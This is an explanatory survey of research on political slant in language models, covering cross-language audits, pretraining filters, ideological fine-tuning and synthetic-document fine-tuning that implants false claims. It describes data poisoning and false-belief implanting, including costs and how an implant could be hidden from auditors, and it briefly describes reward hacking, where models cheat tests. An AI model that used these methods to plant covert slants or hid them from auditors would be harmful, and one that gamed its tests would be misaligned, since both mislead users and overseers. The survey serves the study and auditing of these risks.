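GPT-3.5 is now old, so the team repeated several of the studies on current systems. *Model Audit*, on the paper's companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models completed the state-media phrases more often than the older ones, but they also completed ordinary web phrases more often, so part of the increase comes from better memorization. *Cross-National Audit* again found the link with press freedom, with a correlation of −0.89.

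The rerun misses any slant that both answers share, as matched questions usually do. DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers were already strongly pro-China, so the Chinese answer won only 59% of the comparisons and the model looks nearly even-handed. *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models in the same language and finds DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both languages.

The rerun also drops every question that a model refused in either language, which the original paper did not do. This removed 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their scores cover about three quarters of the test.

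### Do models share their makers' ideology?

Models from different companies give different answers in the same language, which suggests that web text doesn't decide everything. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in as many of the six official United Nations languages as each model supports. They used plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

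Chinese models answering in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models answering in English did. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably. Models from the same country also differed. In English, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's described figures who supported the United States and Europe more favourably than Baidu's did.

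The language of the prompt can't explain those differences within a country. But companies choose their training texts as well as their fine-tuning, and this study can't separate their effects. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes because most of the companies disclose too little. Their title also goes further than their evidence, since they knew where each company was based but not what the people who built the model believed. Because each model rated its own descriptions, some of the differences could also come from how it used the rating scale. For refusals, *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found that where a model came from mattered more than the language of the question.

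### Filtering on purpose

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence of pretraining filters. Simple rules remove documents that are too short, too repetitive or from blocked addresses, a language filter keeps only (for example) English, and a small trained model removes text that looks poorly written. Deliberately planted text can pass through all of these filters, and propaganda can also reach users through live search without the model being trained on it. None of the filters targets political views, and Ceron and colleagues found much the same political lean in collections that different teams had filtered differently.

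A developer could add a filter that does target a subject. The best evidence on how well this works comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, who wanted to keep hazardous biology out of open-weight models. **Their experiments had nothing to do with politics.**

Their filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched every document for a list of technical terms. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted material, and the filter removed those above a set threshold. The process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list had caught, 8.4%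 of the pretraining documents, including many harmless scientific texts.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general knowledge, but scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the unwanted knowledge. They also resisted relearning it during 10,000 steps of further training (each step is one small update to the weights) on 300 million tokens, or pieces of text, about the subject the filter had removed. When developers instead suppress knowledge after pretraining, a few hundred steps usually bring it back. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid that kind of safeguard, but didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

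However, the filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as the Orlin dam example assumed. Filtering therefore does little to stop a chatbot with a search tool from finding and using the missing facts, unless someone also controls the search results.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology. This didn't suppress the knowledge any further and sometimes raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false documents taught them the subject's vocabulary. Replacing facts with consistent false ones seems to be harder than leaving them out, at least when the documents are written one at a time, as these were.

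It is unclear how far these findings apply to politics. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, but not on general tendencies. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text without reliably making their models harder to misuse. By that reasoning, filtering could probably keep a model from learning about an obscure local scandal. A famous massacre would be harder to filter out, because it appears in novels, forum posts and foreign newspapers, often under another name. A political slant would be harder still, because it comes from millions of documents that each contribute a little.

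Outsiders would also find it easier to restore political knowledge than hazardous knowledge to an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues expect that anyone trying to restore hazardous knowledge would struggle to find enough good training text. Text about a censored historical event is often on Wikipedia. Noticing that something is missing may be harder, because a filtered model doesn't refuse the question, and none of the companies O'Brien and colleagues looked at that had mentioned filtering their pretraining data had said precisely what they removed.

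## How far can fine-tuning move a model's political answers?

Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training a model from scratch on filtered data, and it is better suited to changing a model's slant. In experiments, fine-tuning on a few hundred example answers or fewer has moved a left-leaning model to the right, even on subjects the examples didn't mention. The size of the shift is harder to determine because different tests of the same model can give different results.

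### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning follows the same rule as pretraining, but on chosen examples. For each sample answer, the training software calculates a number called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(next piece of the answer | the question and the answer so far)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the piece of text that comes next in the answer, and Σ means a sum over the whole answer. The loss is low if the model was already likely to write that answer, so the software adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

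Suppose a sample answer begins "The minimum wage should stay", and the model gives "stay" a probability of 5% after the first four words. That word adds 3.0 to the loss, but only 0.7 once training has raised its probability to 50%. The extra probability has to come from other words, so "rise" becomes less likely even if no example argues against a rise. Training also changes weights that the model uses to answer questions about policing or abortion, so those answers can change too.

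Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing each matrix (table) of weights, W, and training two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

W′ = W + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with about seven billion parameters, holds about 16.8 million numbers. In a rank-8 update, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the software trains only 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. The product of B and A can still change every number in W, but only in a limited range of patterns. LoRA mostly saves memory rather than computing time, because the software still runs the whole model on every example. Anyone who has B and A can undo the update, but a user who receives only W′ cannot.

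Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of preference training that works on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₊ / q₊) − log(p₋ / q₋)])

In this formula, p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and q₊ and q₋ are the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model made before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how close the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

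Small changes in the probability of each piece of an answer compound over its length. Suppose both answers are 100 pieces long and β is 0.1. If training makes each piece of the preferred answer 12% more likely and each piece of the rejected one 10% less likely, σ rises from 0.5 to about 0.9. The ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's is then over three billion times what it was before training.

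This kind of fine-tuning needs only modest hardware. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, trained models of seven and eight billion parameters with rank-16 updates on a single Nvidia A40, a data-centre chip. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, compressed their models and used an Nvidia T4 with only 16 gigabytes of memory. People without suitable hardware can pay to fine-tune some of OpenAI's closed models over the internet. Writing the training examples used to be the slow part, but in all of these experiments another language model wrote or rewrote at least some of them.

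### The first experiments

The experiments from 2024 used models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly useful as evidence that fine-tuning can change political answers at all. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, made three versions of GPT-3.5. The left-wing version was trained on 34,434 snippets from magazines such as *The Atlantic*, books by left-leaning writers, and left-leaning answers written by GPT-3.5. The right-wing version was trained on 31,848 snippets from sources such as *National Review* and the economist Thomas Sowell, again with some generated answers. The third version, trained on 14,293 snippets, was meant to combine both perspectives. On political questionnaires, the left-wing and right-wing versions moved in the intended directions, and the third scored closer to the centre. These were fairly easy tests, because some of the training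 text already consisted of answers to political questions.

Agiza and colleagues found that the format of the training text affects how far fine-tuning moves a model's political answers. They collected posts from Truth Social, which has a mostly conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. Training on unstructured text changed the model's Political Compass score only slightly, but training had a much stronger effect once a larger model had written a question to go with each post. After training on 9,000 right-leaning examples, a Llama 3 model gave answers that GPT-4 scored close to 20 on a scale from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). That score is based on only five prompts, two of which are identical.

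The same team also made 2,800 right-leaning preference pairs and trained the models on them with DPO. This moved the models to the right too, and produced more coherent answers than training on the raw posts had. One pair is about how to check that a source is credible. The preferred answer relies on Fox News, Breitbart and conservative think tanks, while the rejected one compares several news outlets and fact-checking sites. Training a model toward an ideology can therefore also change which sources it treats as credible.

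Paschalides and colleagues aimed for five positions instead of two: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. They grouped 447 American politicians by the bills they had sponsored together, turned the politicians' public statements into questions and answers, and trained a version of each of three small models for every position. This separated the broad camps better than telling the original models which ideology to adopt. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, the progressive-left versions were 7.4 points to the left of the centrist ones, while the gap with prompts alone was 2.4 points. But the progressive-left and left-wing versions were only about one point apart, a difference that could be due to chance.

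In another test, they asked the models which of 1,000 bills they would co-sponsor, and scored them on the same scale as the politicians, from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The real progressive-left politicians averaged 0.11. The original models, told to be progressive-left, scored between 0.11 and 0.15. The fine-tuned versions scored between 0.23 and 0.26, close to the average for ordinary left-wing politicians. So fine-tuning made the models sound more radical on the questionnaire, but made their choices of bills less like those of the politicians they were supposed to imitate.

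### Spread to other subjects

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues at the University of Southern California trained models on one subject and tested them on others. They had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 1,000 questions on each of six subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on these answers, one subject at a time, after removing questions that touched on the other five.

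GPT-4 labelled each of the models' open-ended answers as left, right or neutral. The score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right). The table shows GPT-3.5's scores before and after training on crime and guns.

| Subject of the test | Original GPT-3.5 | After left-leaning answers on guns | After right-leaning answers on guns |
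|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.11 | −0.98 | +0.92 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.78 | −0.98 | +0.80 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.85 | −0.96 | +0.34 |
| Immigration | −0.29 | −0.95 | +0.71 |
| Race | −0.82 | −0.98 | +0.63 |
| Science | −0.52 | −0.75 | +0.50 |

Fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about guns alone made a model that had leaned left on every subject lean right on all of them. The effect was less reliable in Llama 2. Training it on right-leaning answers about immigration moved its answers about the economy to the right but its answers about guns slightly to the left.

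Fine-tuning Llama 2 on just 100 examples about gender was enough to shift its answers about race and the economy to the left or right, though 100 right-leaning examples barely changed its answers about immigration. Mixing 1,000 political examples into about 50,000 general ones still produced a substantial shift.

These scores probably exaggerate what an ordinary user would notice, because the test prompt asked for an answer reflecting "a distinct political ideology". They measure which side the model takes when asked to take one, rather than how often it gives an opinion without being asked. GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, although three human raters mostly agreed with its labels.

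The examples in that study were deliberately political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether data that looks harmless has the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, on sets of 50 to 200 question-answer pairs. One set contained 200 dry, academic answers about economics that favoured free markets without naming any party or politician. The set passed OpenAI's automatic check for harmful training data. A matching set gave left-leaning answers to the same questions.

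An AI judge scored the models' open answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The free-market set moved answers to new economics questions 0.26 to the right. Across ten other areas, including criminal justice, health and education, the average shift was 0.20, so about three quarters of the effect carried over. The left-leaning set moved answers in those areas 0.20 to the left. Judges from three other model families gave the same directions but somewhat different sizes. Answers to questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed.

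More practical examples had similar effects. A set of 62 business questions, on topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, shifted the model about three quarters as far as the academic economics answers did. Fifty pieces of workplace advice, which tended to attribute individual complaints to wider structures, moved the model left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics set did. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore change the model's political answers without meaning to.

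Some of the changes went far beyond the content of the training answers. When asked about research on race and IQ, a version trained on conversational free-market answers claimed that genes explain most of the gap between Black and white people's scores, a claim the original model had dismissed. Graham and colleagues got their most extreme answers by asking leading questions, so those answers are better evidence of what the model can now write than of what it usually writes.

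Mixing in an equal number of general examples, such as programming questions, reduced the spread. It removed about half of the leftward shift and most of the rightward shift, which remained significant in only two of the ten areas. The leftward training may have been harder to dilute because the original model already leaned left.

Models may store a general political leaning as well as views on particular subjects, which could explain why fine-tuning on one subject shifts answers on others. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the internal activity of models fine-tuned towards different sides. It identifies some neurons (small computing units in the network) that affect political answers on every subject and others that affect only one. It proposes freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning to limit the shift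 on other subjects.

### Style and taste

Training text can shift a model's political answers even when it contains few political opinions. In one experiment, a researcher had a small OpenAI model rewrite 848 passages from an essay on evolution by the nineteenth-century naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. An AI judge rated almost all the rewritten passages as politically neutral, and more of the rest as left-wing than right-wing. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 scored significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass. Training on an equal mix of rewritten and original passages had a smaller effect.

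Graham and colleagues found something similar outside politics. They fine-tuned a model on accurate answers about food safety, rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine with much talk of purity and contamination. The rewritten advice was still accurate, but the fine-tuned model became more accepting of pseudoscience. When a user asked about a phone mast that supposedly caused intrusive thoughts, it sympathised with the user's distress, whereas the original model had firmly corrected the mistake.

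Graham and colleagues also trained a model on 100 answers about music that favored country over pop and hip-hop. The model moved from the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass to the right-authoritarian one. They suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers and answers other questions as that person might. It could have learned from internet text which Americans tend to like country music and what their politics tend to be.

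Other cultural hints have not produced a clear political shift. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one version of a Qwen model to support coastal teams and another to support southern teams. The first was expected to become more liberal and the second more conservative. On nine political questions, the two versions mostly gave similar answers, with no clear lean. Both occasionally gave extreme answers, such as rating support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9 when the original model nearly always gave 9. This looks more like general disruption than a change of ideology.

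### Could a prompt do the same?

If a model is only guessing at an author's politics, a few examples in its prompt might be enough to shift its answers. Graham and colleagues tested this by giving the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers and telling it to keep the same values on all topics. The free-market examples moved its answers to new economics questions 0.21 to the right, almost as far as fine-tuning had, but hardly changed its answers in the other ten areas. Left-leaning examples affected other areas much more, and produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompt contained five examples and the fine-tuned model had trained on 200.

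Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, tested prompting without training any models. They asked 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Telling a model in the system prompt to take a left-wing or right-wing position changed few answers for most models, including GPT-4.1. Putting example political questions with answers in the user's prompt had a larger effect, which grew with the number of examples.

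But when Bianchi and colleagues reversed the test questions, so that "yes" meant less freedom, most models moved in the wrong direction. The examples may have changed how readily those models answered "yes" rather than which policies they supported. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, two small OpenAI models from 2025, shifted consistently in all six languages tested. This suggests that some newer models follow political cues in a prompt more reliably, but not whether they are also easier to fine-tune.

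### Does the political content matter?

The Political Compass experiments by Kamal and colleagues seem to undermine much of this evidence. Across four models, four kinds of task and the test's two scales, they found a significant shift in 26 of 32 cases after training on neutral text and in 24 of 32 after training on political text. A model's shift after training on *National Review* might therefore have little to do with the magazine's conservatism.

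However, Kamal and colleagues grouped their datasets by whether they were about politics, regardless of which side they favoured, and counted shifts in scores regardless of direction. If left-wing text moved a model left and right-wing text moved it right, both would simply count as shifts. Rozado's left-wing and right-wing versions started from the same model but ended up giving different political answers, as did those of Chen and colleagues, and a general disturbance from fine-tuning can't explain that difference.

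It could still explain part of the distance between each version and the original. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on balanced answers to the same economics questions, which helps check this. The table compares the results on three kinds of test. In the forced choices, the model picked between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions.

| Training answers | Political Compass (economic, social) | Left-leaning picks in forced choices | Shift in open answers outside economics |
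|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | −8.4, −8.1 | 70% | – |
| Left-leaning, academic | −10.0, −9.5 | 86% | 0.20 left |
| Balanced, academic | −3.5, −5.7 | 59% | 0.05 right |
| Right-leaning, academic | −4.0, −6.6 | 42% | 0.20 right |
| Right-leaning, conversational | +1.4, −6.0 | 33% | 0.13 right |

In the model's open answers, which are closer to what users read, fine-tuning on the academic right-leaning set had four times the effect of fine-tuning on the balanced one. On the Political Compass, however, the balanced set moved the model slightly further right. Someone who saw only the Political Compass scores might conclude, like Kamal and colleagues, that the content made no difference. The conversational right-leaning version also scored furthest right on the Political Compass, although its open answers moved less than those of the academic version.

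Part of the problem is that GPT-4.1 started with an economic score of −8.4 on a scale that ends at −10. It had little room to move left, so almost any disturbance would probably push it right. Similarly, in the Trump-style experiment, the original model scored close to the libertarian end of the social scale, so a move towards the authoritarian end would be expected from either disruption or imitating Trump. Training on the same essay in several other people's styles would help to show which was responsible.

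Open answers don't always separate the effects either. When Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, the balanced set moved open answers 0.06 to the right, further than the right-leaning set did (0.04). The left-leaning set moved them 0.09 to the left.

A better measure is the gap between versions trained on opposite answers to the same questions, since any effect of fine-tuning that doesn't depend on content should appear in both. By that measure, the content clearly matters, but much more for GPT-4.1 than for Gemma 3. The gap in open answers was 0.40 for GPT-4.1 and 0.13 for Gemma 3. In forced choices, it was 44 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for Gemma 3. Neither is a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), so these figures may not apply to the models most people now use.

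## Can fine-tuning change what a model states as fact?

In August 2022, about 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state's constitution. As an experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model to say that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. Such training can change a model's answers to different degrees. The model may repeat the false result only when asked directly about the vote, or it may also rely on it in related answers, such as advice to a Kansas clinic about the law. When a user objects, the model may defend the claim or drop it.

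Researchers often say that a model "believes" a claim it has taken on more deeply. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, use the word loosely to mean that a model behaves consistently with a claim across many contexts. They leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

### Examples, documents and direct edits

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on questions paired with false answers. If the examples are all alike, the model may learn little beyond those answers, as with the storm explanation in the Orlin example. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how much variety matters by training models on 40,000 texts about one false claim. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description repeated the claim about as readily as models trained on varied documents, but relied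 on it much less when answering related questions. Invented conversations worked as well as documents if the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words, so the question-and-answer format isn't itself the problem.

Wang and colleagues' method, synthetic document fine-tuning, uses another language model to write varied documents that present a claim as true. That model receives a long description of a world in which the claim is true and extracts the key facts. For each fact, it lists the kinds of document that might mention it, such as news reports or textbook chapters, then writes and revises many examples of each. The researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents as if they were extra pretraining text. In Slocum and colleagues' work, writing 40,000 documents for a claim cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model, and the target model usually adopted a claim after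 training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

Direct editing changes a stored fact without training on any documents. The best-known early method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It treats a matrix of weights, W, as a lookup table. A list of numbers, k, stands for a subject such as France's capital, and multiplying it by W gives another list that leads the model to write "Paris". To make the model write "Rome" instead, the editor works out a list v′ that would produce "Rome" and changes the matrix:

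W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1

Here u is a list of numbers that the editor chooses, and uᵀk is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of u and k. The new matrix gives W′k = v′. For any other subject, k₀, the output changes by (v′ − Wk)(uᵀk₀), which is zero only if uᵀk₀ is zero. An edit to France's capital can also change the model's answers about subjects represented by similar numbers, perhaps other capitals or other facts about France. AlphaEdit, a newer method, limits this damage by choosing changes that have almost no effect on a large sample of reference text.

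### Testing how deep a change goes

Slocum and colleagues compared three methods on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 false claims that ranged from plausible to absurd. The methods were the best of 20 persuasive system prompts, direct editing with AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
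| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days and never imposed the tariffs |
| Recent event before that date | 5 | Kansas voters approved the abortion amendment |
| Subtle technical error | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Blatant falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

To see whether the models relied on a claim, the researchers set tasks that depended on it without mentioning it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. An AI judge decided whether each answer fit the true version or the false one. Direct editing mostly failed on these tasks. System prompts and synthetic documents both worked well, except with blatantly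 false claims in practical tasks like the oven code.

The researchers then challenged the models in three ways. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had a second AI model argue against it over four turns. In the Kansas example, the model with the false system prompt went back to saying that voters had rejected the amendment. The directly edited model also gave the true result, so the edit had had little effect. The model trained on documents kept saying that the amendment had passed. When asked to find the error in its own false account, it only quibbled about the abortion ban that had supposedly followed. In the debate, it defended the result with details from its training documents, such as high turnout in rural counties.

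Letting a model reason for longer didn't weaken the implanted claims either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before it answered. The claims persisted to about the same degree at every length, and the reasoning changed position partway through in at most 10% of cases. The claims also carried over into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

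In their last test, the researchers used probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether the statement it is processing is true. Ordinary probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true, whether they came from prompts or documents. The researchers then trained a stricter probe to distinguish 20 false claims from 20 true ones, all implanted in a smaller model. It missed all five false claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier recent events, but it caught the less plausible ones. The probe may partly have picked up on the style of the synthetic documents, which contain unusually many words expressing surprise, so this result doesn't prove that the model represents those claims as false.

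Seven of the 24 claims are political by a reasonable count. Six concern recent events, including the Kansas vote, the collapse of Estonia's government and the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria. The seventh is that Western intelligence agencies faked the Berlin Wall. The other 17 are about subjects such as physics, cooking and sport. So there is fairly good evidence that documents can implant a false account of a recent political event, but much less evidence on whether they can make a model deny a famous historical one.

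### Why implausible claims hold less well

The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions and found that it explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The model's verbal ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted much less.

A model can treat a blatant falsehood as true in one setting and false in another. After training on documents that stated an inverse cube law of gravity, a model used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text about it. This is probably because the law conflicts with much of what the model learned in pretraining about orbits, tides and satellites, and the new documents leave most of that knowledge in place. A false claim about the result of one state's referendum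 would conflict with far less of what the model had learned.

Blatant falsehoods also needed more varied documents. One such falsehood was that programmers commonly mark code with a comment telling reviewers to ignore what follows. The model supported this claim in 80% of its answers after training on 40,000 different documents, but in only 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

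By this reasoning, fine-tuning should more easily make a model give false answers about an obscure vote than about a famous massacre. The vote should also be easier to filter out of the training texts.

Attributing the claims to famous institutions implanted them no better than attributing them to invented institutions or to nobody. The researchers also added a notice to every document stating that it was synthetic and intended to make a language model believe something false, but this weakened the implanting of only the blatant falsehoods. A developer who trains a model on an archive of debunked propaganda, with a short warning above each item, might therefore still teach it some of the propaganda. Implanting failed when the model was trained on conversations in which the system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true. The model learned to state the claim when told to pretend and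 gave the true answer otherwise.

### A worked example: a false date for the dam

Suppose the Orlin dam opened in 1971 and collapsed in 2021, three years after engineers first warned Orlin Power. The company wants a model to say the dam collapsed in 2017, before that warning. The table shows how a tester could measure how far the change went.

| Question | After a shallow change | After a deep change |
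|---|---|---|
| When did the Orlin dam collapse? | 2017 | 2017 |
| Which dams failed in 2021? | Includes Orlin | Leaves Orlin out |
| How old was the dam when it failed? | 50 years | 46 years |
| Did the owner ignore any warnings? | Yes, for three years | No, nobody had warned it |
| Write a timeline for a museum display. | Repairs postponed in 2019 at a dam that fell in 2017 | A consistent false history |
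| The inquiry says 2021. Are you sure? | Returns to 2021 | Defends 2017, perhaps with invented evidence |
| Here are both accounts. Which is true? | The 2021 account | The 2017 account |

Asking the direct question doesn't distinguish the two. The question about warnings shows that changing a date deeply also requires changing related facts. If the collapse happened in 2017, a warning in 2018 would have come too late, so the company's documents must also change the account of the warnings. This is partly why Wang and colleagues start from a full description of the false world.

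The tester should put the same questions to the original model first, since a model that is bad at arithmetic might get the dam's age wrong anyway. Showing the model a search result with the true date would be a poor test, because it would mostly show how much the model relies on what it has just retrieved. Slocum and colleagues found that a realistic search result greatly weakened implanted claims, but a false search result also led the original model to abandon facts it had right.

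### Follow-ups from 2026

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally takes a separate training run for each set of claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents supporting false claims, with the relevant claim placed before each document. Then they gave the model new claims, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and measured how often it acted on them without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

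The effect was still shallower than with a separate training run for each claim, and the model abandoned the claim more often when a user objected. Further training that penalised any mention of the prompt improved the scores, but the improvement is hard to interpret because the test measures the same behaviour that this training targeted. The claims came from 31 subject areas, only two of which were politics and geopolitics.

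Passing the depth tests may not guarantee much. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examines reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to cheat this way tend to misbehave in other ways too. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable prevents this wider misbehaviour, so Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model endorsed the idea in direct questions, in related tasks and when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on their measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't trained on the documents.

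They had more success with documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, a connection the model didn't already have. They concluded that synthetic documents can create a new association more predictably than they can override an old one. The documents in the failed experiment may also have strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and bad behaviour. "Cheating is acceptable here" is also closer to a value judgment than to a date or a vote count, so the result is weaker evidence about plain facts.

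*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on synthetic documents about three subjects closer to politics: factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. This changed the sentiment of their answers to direct questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect a practical task, a test of gender bias. Examples of opinions, like those in the previous section, may therefore change a model's slant more effectively than implanted facts. The study may have found such different effects on practical tasks from *Believe It or Not* because the oven code in the latter depended directly on the baking temperature, whereas a fact about factory farming doesn't determine what anyone should do about it.

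### Side effects

Teaching a model new facts can make it less reliable about others, even if the new facts are true. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of examples that contained facts the models hadn't already learned. The models learned these examples much more slowly than examples that matched their existing knowledge. Their invented answers increased in proportion to the number of new facts they learned.

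*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two possible reasons why fine-tuning on new facts can cause hallucinations. A fine-tuned model seems to answer unfamiliar questions the way its training examples did, so if those examples gave confident answers to questions beyond its knowledge, it learns to do the same. Names from the new facts also become more likely to appear in unrelated contexts, so a model that has just learned who owned the Orlin dam might name Orlin Power as the owner of other dams.

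Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real. Models trained on synthetic documents about a single false claim became worse at telling the two apart. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a company that checked only those scores would miss the problem. The one model trained on many claims kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger also cite earlier research showing that directly editing a model can harm its general abilities.

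A model trained heavily on a claim also tends to bring it up where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that government advisers had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The model then mentioned Relyvrio when asked how regulators assess treatments for rare diseases in general. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this, as did starting every synthetic document with the same marker, which taught the model to raise the subject mainly when the marker was present.

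This tendency can help auditors, because asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted claim. This probably worked because the training documents kept describing the claim as surprising. Someone who wanted to hide a claim could avoid such words.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning means trying to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. Training a model to withhold this knowledge is a weak form of unlearning, because a little further training usually undoes it. Wang and colleagues instead tried to overwrite the knowledge by fine-tuning models on documents containing false information about hazardous topics. The models then almost always gave the false version, even in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The models' other abilities were unaffected.

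O'Brien and colleagues had no such success when they added false biology to pretraining. Part of the difference may be consistency, since they had their documents written one at a time, while Wang and colleagues based all of theirs on one description of a false world. Slocum and colleagues found that agreement with such a description greatly strengthened the effect. O'Brien and colleagues also measured how much correct knowledge remained, while Wang and colleagues measured whether the model gave the true or the false version.

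A model that states the false version of a fact may still store the true one in its weights. A tougher test would retrain the model on the true versions of some overwritten facts and check whether it recovers the others too. Wang and colleagues studied hazardous topics rather than political ones, but the same method could in principle overwrite facts about a political event.

### Fine-tuning for accuracy

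The same methods can make a model more accurate. Slocum and colleagues used the same procedure to implant 20 true claims and 20 false ones. A developer could use it to teach an old model about an election held after its training data ended. The method does not favour true claims over false ones, except that implausible claims are harder to implant.

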